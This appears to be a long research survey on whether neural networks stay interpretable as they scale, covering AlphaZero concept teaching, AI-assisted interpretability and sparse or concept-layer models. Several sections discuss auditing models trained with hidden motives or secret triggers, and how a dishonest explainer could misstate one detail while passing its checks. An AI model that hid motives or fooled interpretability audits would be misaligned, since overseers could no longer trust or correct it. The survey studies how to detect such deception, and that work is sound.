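| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

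The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an average) of 0.12, but that seems too small. The results were eight gains, three zeros and two losses, adding up to 11 puzzles, and that much variation implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be unlikely to occur by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

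It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, and they acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely with players who are always looking for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for other concepts before taking the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's own positions. But those positions also improved its play in random positions, so some of the learning was general.

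The puzzles do contain ideas that strong players tend to miss. In one, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight together worth six. Without the pawn move, this sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two, and called AlphaZero's plan in another of them "not natural".

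Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain positions, and that AlphaZero has learned different associations. If so, much of what grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero is when to use familiar ideas, which should be easier than learning ideas with no human counterpart.

### New words for machine concepts

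Schut and colleagues could teach with puzzles because every position has a best move to show. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will generally need new words for machine concepts. If researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume that it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it represents. A useful word should be specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse, and people must be able to learn its meaning.

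One objection is that models will come to share people's concepts as they grow, making new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed as models approached human level, but that superhuman models will probably widen it again. Olah similarly expects models' concepts to become increasingly alien past human level. Hewitt and colleagues argue for this prediction but do not test it with measurements. Another objection is that people can describe anything with existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to having to explain what a house is every time one comes up.

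They also propose creating such words by adding a word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the vector for that word. In one test, Gemma, an open model from Google, rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for the answers it rated highly. When they asked for extremely "good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" answers. Asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused to give one. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers, so the researchers learned something about Gemma's standards from the word, though the difference in ratings was small.

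In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested learned words more thoroughly in Gemma 3 4B. They trained words for seven simple properties, such as flattery and short answers. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the examples it had learned from. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, while the best one-word synonyms closed 39%. Gemma could also follow a word without being able to describe it well. A word that made it say "like" more often closed the whole gap, but Gemma's description of that word closed only 32%.

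Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model. Both models respond to "lack" as a request for brevity. People don't use the word that way, but they are familiar with the concept of brevity.

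These experiments mostly test whether new words can express concepts that people already have. One word came closer to expressing a machine concept, because it stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. People could use this word to ask for such answers without knowing what the answers have in common.

### Concepts that people can learn, use or never grasp

If a superhuman network has a concept that people lack, people may be able to learn it fully, may learn to use it without being able to state it, or may find it too complex to learn.

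The chess study fits the second possibility best. The grandmasters solved more puzzles without being told what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice only loosely, as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, and they say it isn't clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. A player who has learned a concept this way could predict some of AlphaZero's moves but couldn't explain them to anyone else, so prediction has improved more than legibility.

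There is less evidence that people can learn such concepts fully. Wentworth expects people to recognise a new natural concept when they meet it, but the grandmasters missed more than half of the final puzzles. They had only a few examples and limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters might learn more if they could play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

The study provides almost no evidence about concepts that are too complex to learn, because its method tends to exclude them. It looks for one simple direction per plan and discards any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. The 97.6% of candidates that failed this test may include some that are too complex, but many were probably noise or already known. The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve could also be too hard for people, but with four puzzles each,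 chance is just as plausible an explanation. Some of AlphaZero's moves may involve no concept at all. If a move is best only because of how thousands of possible continuations turn out, there may be no shorter explanation to learn.

This is modest evidence for the prediction behind Olah's curve that a superhuman network can have ideas that the best human players don't use. It also fits his guess that such ideas would be useful but take work to absorb. But it doesn't show that understandability falls as networks get stronger, because Schut and colleagues tested concepts from only one stage of AlphaZero's development. To measure a fall, they would have to teach concepts from weaker and stronger versions and compare how much people learned. It also doesn't show any effect of size, since AlphaZero's network had the same number of parameters throughout training.

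The point where the fall begins would also depend on who is trying to understand the network. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts from examples. For most chess players, the fall would probably begin with programs much weaker than AlphaZero.

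## Using stronger models to interpret other models

If the point where networks become too hard to understand depends on who is studying them, people may be able to leave some of the interpreting to AI systems. Hubinger suggested that such help might prevent the final fall in Olah's curve. Researchers now use language models to explain other models' activations, run experiments on those models and search them for hidden goals.

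### The bootstrapping argument

The hope that this will keep working as models grow rests on four premises:

1. Interpreting a network is a task that models can do.
2. Models get better at it as they scale.
3. A model that people trust can interpret a somewhat stronger one well enough for people to decide whether to trust that one too.
4. People can repeat the step, using the newly trusted model to interpret the next.

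If all four hold, people could eventually understand models far stronger than any they could interpret alone. But the argument fails if models become harder to interpret faster than they become better interpreters. Suppose a model has 1 million mechanisms and the best trusted explainer can explain 100,000 of them. If each new generation multiplies the number explained by *g* and the number of mechanisms by *h*, the share explained after *n* generations is

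10% × (*g*/*h*)ⁿ.

| Generation | Explainers improve faster (*g* = 5, *h* = 3) | Subjects grow faster (*g* = 3, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | 28% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 46% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 77% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.8% |

Explainers improve in both columns, but the gap closes in only one. Even in that column, the number of unexplained mechanisms rises from 900,000 to 18.5 million by the fourth generation before it falls to zero. The third premise also has to hold at every step. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is about 60%.

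### Self-interpretation in four sizes of Qwen

Earlier evidence for the second premise was mixed. Bills and colleagues' scores rose only slowly with stronger explainers, and Paulo and colleagues found no gain from using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 3.1 70B. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. In that study, Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters interpreted their own activations.

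The researchers asked each model to "Tell me about" one of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, recorded its activations and subtracted the average over all topics. They then inserted the resulting vector *h* into a second prompt, in place of a word, and asked the same model what it meant. Models aren't used to reading their middle layers' activations as words, so the researchers trained an *adapter* to convert them:

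*f*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*.

Training changed only *W* and *b*, not the model. To score a description, a separate program compared it with all the topics and checked whether the right one was among the 100 closest. Guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

The models scored under 2% at every size without an adapter, but with one, their scores rose steadily with size. Larger models also know more about most topics, so as a baseline for general knowledge, the researchers asked each model to describe a topic, such as bananas, without using its name or obvious synonyms. They scored these descriptions in the same way. The baseline levelled off at an intermediate size, while self-interpretation kept improving up to 72 billion parameters, so greater knowledge of the topics can't explain all of the improvement.

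The adapters could explain some of it, because *W* has as many entries as the square of the model's width, so wider models get larger adapters. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, and at each model's best layer, the right topic ranked first 39.9% of the time for the 14B model and 32.3% for the 32B model. But the 32B model did better when the researchers averaged over the middle half of the layers.

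The task also favours the optimistic side of the argument, because every model had to identify the same familiar topics, each named in the original prompt. A larger model probably has many more concepts and mechanisms than a small one, and the test didn't cover the additional ones. The results show that explainers improve on a fixed set of concepts, but not whether they improve fast enough to keep up with everything else a larger model learns.

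Pepper and colleagues also had Llama models label their own SAE features. They tested each label by having the model write text to match it and checking whether the feature was active on that text. The 8B model's labels succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 51% for the labels used in training. The 70B model's labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for its training labels. The larger model improved more on its training labels, but the two SAEs differed, and a stronger model may also write better test text.

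### Stronger explainers and more similar ones

When a model interprets itself, the explainer and the subject get larger together, so researchers have to keep the subject fixed to measure how much a better explainer helps. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained adapters that let one model read another's activations, and larger explainers generally did better. A 4-billion-parameter explainer also nearly matched a 12-billion-parameter model that read its own activations. This supports the third premise, but the questions were about the content of short texts the subject had read, not about how it processed them.

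Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that an explainer model's strength can matter less than its similarity to the model it explains. They trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. The two scores below are out of 100. The first measures how well explanations of SAE features matched reference labels, and the second measures how well explanations of whole activation vectors predicted where similar activations would occur.

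| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The 70B model explained the much weaker subject model less well than the subject model explained itself. Much of its disadvantage came from having to translate between the two models' activation spaces, since it did far better when the researchers first trained it to map one onto the other. Even then, it did worse on whole activations than a simple method, which scored 38.9 by copying the label of the most similar feature in the training data.

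One problem for the bootstrapping argument is that the most accurate explainer of a new model may be a copy of that model, which is no more trustworthy than the original. An older model that people already trust would be safer but might understand less. Better alignment between activation spaces could reduce this trade-off.

### Agents, oracles and autoencoders

Some explainers can also run their own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 agent that used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to study vision models. MAIA could find the images that most activated a neuron, generate new images and edit them. If a neuron responded to dogs on grass, for example, the agent could remove the grass and measure the neuron's activation again. On artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an earlier automated method, and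 slightly preferred them to explanations written by people. More recent agents, such as the one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, can do activation patching.

An agent still has to work out what to test. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained models to answer questions about activations directly, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They used about a million training examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations. More varied training data generally improved the results.

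The researchers tested the oracles on secrets that they or others had trained into models. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on the ordinary Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading a model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly.

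*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Including only the name prevents this shortcut. But Karvonen and colleagues note that oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt, and that their answers don't show how the subject model reached its output.

An oracle also needs someone to ask the right question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training an explainer to describe whatever an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is like an SAE with written text in the middle instead of a list of features. One copy of the subject model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone.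 Training rewards both copies for a small reconstruction error. The researchers built NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. These NLAs reproduced 60–80% of the variation in activations.

The NLA for Opus did best on four of five tests with known answers. The researchers gave each NLA a different training budget and warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison, so this encouraging result may not be due to scale.

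Agents can use these explanations too. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden motive. Agents without access to the model's training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

### Checking an explanation that nobody can judge

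People can check whether a text mentions a bridge, but they may have no way to judge an explanation of a superhuman model's reasoning. An NLA's reconstruction score requires no human judgement, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Similarly, a witness who describes "the tall man in the red coat" may help police pick out the right person even if the coat was orange.

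In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor from one publicly released natural language autoencoder (NLA) to judge that NLA's own explanations. The reconstructor ranked the NLA's explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the right explanation with one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

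Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training progressed, explanations of a model's activations became more useful for predicting its behaviour but also included more unsupported details. A different training objective, which models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, preserved this improvement and limited the growth in unsupported details.

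One reply is to score explanations by whether they predict something new. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested claims that part of a prompt was causing a model's behaviour by editing that part and checking whether the behaviour changed. Predictors that could use NLAs and similar tools did no better than one that read only the transcript. Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, spent a night adjusting the tools' prompts and settings but did not improve the results. The explanations usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but where the edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% explicitly linked them as cause and effect.

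This result is the most discouraging one for current explainers, because a large part of understanding a model should be the ability to predict the effect of a change. But the problem may be that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. An agent that can run experiments would not be limited in this way.

A second reply is to test explainers on questions with known answers. The secret words and the hidden motive are such tests, and the tools helped there. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made similar tests from facts that a model represents but can't reliably report. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. The model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text.

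Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than either when it read only the text, so the same facts wouldn't work as a test for it. Researchers would need facts that Opus represents but can't report, and that people can verify. Such facts may become scarcer as models improve. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting secrets in a model, but a narrow behaviour they add may be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training.

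Checking an explanation is often easier than finding it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before anything in the conversation supported this. Researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples let them confirm the idea without having to trust the explainer.

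Researchers can also test explanations by experiment. In one case, Opus was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and shifted Opus's activations along the difference between them. This made Opus switch to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This kind of test doesn't require a person to know in advance what the model was planning.

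Checking is much harder when the claim is that something is absent. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden motive, and an audit finds it 15% of the time with no false alarms. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%,

barely lower than before.

### Shared blind spots and dishonest explainers

If the failures were independent, repeating the audit 20 times would reduce the chance of missing a hidden motive to 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Repetition wouldn't help if every audit failed for the same reason.

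An NLA may share failures with the model it interprets and with the model that grades it. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the subject, so they may be unable to put into words whatever the subject can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a secret trigger that a model can't describe but that other tools can detect in its activations. They also began training with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. If Claude's summaries omit a certain kind of computation, the NLA might learn to omit it too, and a grader from the same family might miss the omission.

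An interpreter copied from the model it explains can also repeat what that model learned in training instead of decoding its activations. In the hidden-motive audit, the NLA was initialized from the audited model, which had been trained on text about a fictional Oxford study of the biases it was exploiting. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the study. It might have decoded this from the activations or recalled it from that training. Either would help an auditor, but only the first would show what the model was representing at that moment.

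An explainer from another model family would probably share fewer of the target model's blind spots, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that it would be less accurate. Researchers could measure this trade-off by planting the same secrets in several models and comparing which secrets are missed by a copy of the target model and by an unrelated explainer. If the two missed different secrets, it would be worth using both despite the unrelated explainer's lower accuracy.

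An explainer might also mislead people deliberately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that an NLA would be honest even if the model it describes weren't, because training rewards complete descriptions. They found little sign that the NLA's two halves pass information in a hidden code, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But Denamganaï's result suggests that a single false claim barely lowers the reward, so a dishonest explainer could misstate an important detail while describing nearly everything else correctly.

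### When the true explanation is too long

Even an honest and accurate explainer might produce more text than people can read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining a single layer's activations across a 10,000-token transcript would therefore produce 5 million tokens, or roughly 250 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Condensing the explanations loses information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut them to two or three sentences, reconstruction of the activations became much worse.

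Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This made it easier to detect invented facts, which leave traces throughout a passage, but harder to find secret words, which show up mainly at one position. A short summary can therefore still be useful when the important information is spread out, but it can easily miss something that happens at a single token.

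People may not need to read everything if models can teach them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model would keep track of what a person already understands, explain the next idea, answer questions and adjust. For example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play, and design puzzles to teach it.

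Teaching can make a long explanation manageable by spreading it over time, but the learner still relies on the teacher to choose what to leave out. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach needs a cooperative model and may not suit high-stakes cases where the model could be deceptive. They suggest that researchers could question a model while changing its activations, so that it would have to keep any false story consistent with the results. They also expect teaching to be hard to evaluate, because every conversation depends on the learner. A simple test would be whether people who took the lessons predict the model's behaviour in new situations better than people who only read its transcripts.

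## Training models to stay understandable as they grow

Developers can train a model to be easier to understand, instead of using AI to interpret it after training. This approach has produced the best-controlled experiments on scale. Researchers train models of many sizes with the same recipe and measure them all in the same way, so small and large models differ in little besides parameters, data and compute. But the results apply directly only to models trained with that recipe.

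### A layer of labelled concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained models to build their outputs partly from named concepts. They had a language model tag about 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into over 33,000 concepts. In a blind test, people rated how well labels fitted the words most typical of each concept. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by people. The researchers then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text.

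The researchers added a layer that splits the vector *h* from the last transformer layer into three parts before the model uses it to score tokens:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*.

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, *u* is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and *r* is the remainder. The scoring step is linear, so each token's score is also a sum of three parts. If "goalkeeper" scores 8, for example, 5 points might come from labelled concepts such as football, 2 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the remainder. The remainder corresponds to an SAE's reconstruction error in an ordinary model, but here training pushes it towards zero.

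The researchers used four measures:

- *Detection* is the error in predicting which labelled concepts a passage contains, so lower is better.
- *Separation* is how strongly *k* and *u* vary together. Lower is again better, because it means that the labelled and unlabelled concepts carry different information.
- *Contribution* is the share of a token's score that comes from *k* and *u* instead of *r*, ignoring plus and minus signs.
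- *Agreement with labels* is a rating from 1 to 5. A language model looks at the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most and judges how well they match the concept's label.

They trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, called a diffusion model, fills in blanked-out tokens. For each kind, they used four compute budgets and four to six model sizes per budget, covering about three orders of magnitude of compute in all.

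All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. For a fixed compute budget, a larger model trained on less text did better at detection and separation, while a smaller model trained on more text agreed better with the human-readable labels. Contribution depended on both model size and the amount of training text.

Over this range, larger models also didn't lose more capability from the concept layer than smaller ones did. Prediction error fell slightly faster with compute when models had the layer than when they didn't. Madsen and colleagues don't consider this a real advantage, because the layer handicaps the smallest models. The list of concepts is the same length at every model size, so the layer holds about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% at 8 billion.

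### How far to trust the trend

Training directly rewards three of the four measures, so they improve partly because larger models are better at meeting their training targets. Training does not directly reward agreement with labels, which is therefore the most informative measure. Contribution is the least informative because it includes concepts that nobody has named. If 10% of a token's score came from labelled concepts, 70% from unlabelled ones and 20% from the remainder, contribution would be 0.8.

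The fixed list also limits what we can learn from the experiment about coverage. A larger model has more room for the same 33,000 concepts, so it could represent them more cleanly without the rest of what it has learned becoming any clearer.

To test whether the trends continue, the researchers fitted curves to the small diffusion models' results and used them to predict the results for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. One set of curves used only total compute, and the other used parameters and data separately.

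| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Separation (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Contribution | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Agreement with labels | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Across the small models of both kinds, the compute-only curves explained 49% to 75% of the variance, and the other curves explained 62% to 94%. The curves that fit better didn't always predict better. For separation, the compute-only curve was too pessimistic, but the other curve was too optimistic by a larger margin.

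The match for detection is less impressive than it looks, because rounding to 0.002 hides most of the difference between a good detector and a useless one. If each passage contained ten of the 33,000 concepts and all the concepts were equally common, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,000 would have an error of about 0.003.

The measured value for separation also makes the model look better than it did at other stages. The researchers took it after a second stage of training, in which they changed the penalty that keeps *k* and *u* apart. The value was 1.91 at the end of the main run and 2.86 after a final stage of training on instructions, worse than either prediction. Separation had worsened sharply in the last third of the main run. The researchers blame their training schedule, which by then was blanking out most of the text and replacing the model's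 predicted concepts with the correct labels less often. They hadn't seen this problem in their small-scale tests, so those tests were an imperfect guide to the large model.

Steering was another weak point. After the main training run, the researchers added concepts' directions to the model's activations to make it write about those concepts. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered. On a score out of 2 that combines expressing the concept with writing well, steering got 1.02, while describing the concept in the prompt got 1.16. Further training, some of it with steering applied, raised the steering score to 1.15. Built-in steering that works about as well as prompting is useful, but it is modest evidence that the model's concepts mean what their labels suggest.

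More fundamentally, all four measures test the added layer and not the transformer beneath it. The layer could show that a concept such as "criminal law" made the word "guilty" more likely, but not how the transformer computed that the concept applied. A labelled concept can also carry hidden information, and Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. They say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. They work for Guide Labs, which builds and serves such models, so it would be valuable for someone else to repeat the experiment.

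### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself simpler. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

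The researchers measured understandability by the size of the circuits needed for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights connecting these parts. They took the geometric mean of the sizes across tasks to stop one huge circuit from dominating. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections, the geometric mean is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505.

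The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. In it, one neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copied the second neuron's sign to the end of the text.

A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to omit the second closing bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

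Whether scale helps depends on what grows. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both improved. A million connections average 100 per neuron across 10,000 neurons but 10 per neuron across 100,000, so a wider model can keep its computations more separate. More training text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger, whereas in the Guide Labs models it improved agreement with labels. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep circuits simple with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

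Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability, partly because today's chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the compute requirement and the limit on nonzero weights as problems.

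Limiting how many neurons are active may take fewer resources than limiting how many connections they have. *Sparse Transformer* compared 35 small models trained on children's stories, varying the number of active neurons and the width of the layers separately. Cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same prediction error. The model with the clearest neurons needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model with about the same error. These models had only five layers, so nobody knows whether these ratios would hold for a large chatbot.

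### Whether the small circuits are real

A replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It also found that the search for circuits can produce ones the model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the corresponding sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

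In another test, a model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences that named a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on this shortcut and the full model didn't. The replication fixed the parts left out of each circuit at zero instead of at their averages, which may have made the problem worse.

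A wider model gives the search more parts to choose from, and so more chances to find a small circuit that happens to work. This may explain some of the improvement that Gao and colleagues found with width. They checked that deleting a circuit ruins the model's performance on the task, but a circuit can contain necessary parts and still misrepresent how the model uses them.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to work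 on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that holds up |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the sixfold difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights clearer. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no short rule that passes. The experiment didn't compare sparse models of different sizes.

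### Opacity as a result of training

Sparse and ordinary models can predict text equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to analyze. How hard a network is to understand therefore depends partly on how developers train it, not only on its size or ability. The Guide Labs results support this less directly, since an ordinary model has no concept layer to measure. They do show that when training rewards a clear set of concepts, a larger model can use those concepts better.

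Developers don't train ordinary frontier models with either kind of pressure, so neither line of work shows whether those models become easier or harder to understand as they grow. Gao and colleagues suggest indirect ways to find out, for example by building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and looking for the same circuit motifs in frontier models.

Another approach is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations. In a small test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to use the other type. Training a sparse model to match everything a frontier model does would take too much compute, so the researchers suggest matching only a narrow, important behaviour such as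 deception.

OpenAI cautioned in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that the approach is not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems. Even if it needed little compute, a circuit for a complex behaviour could be far too large for a person to read. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, training could make a model easier to understand only by making it worse at those tasks.
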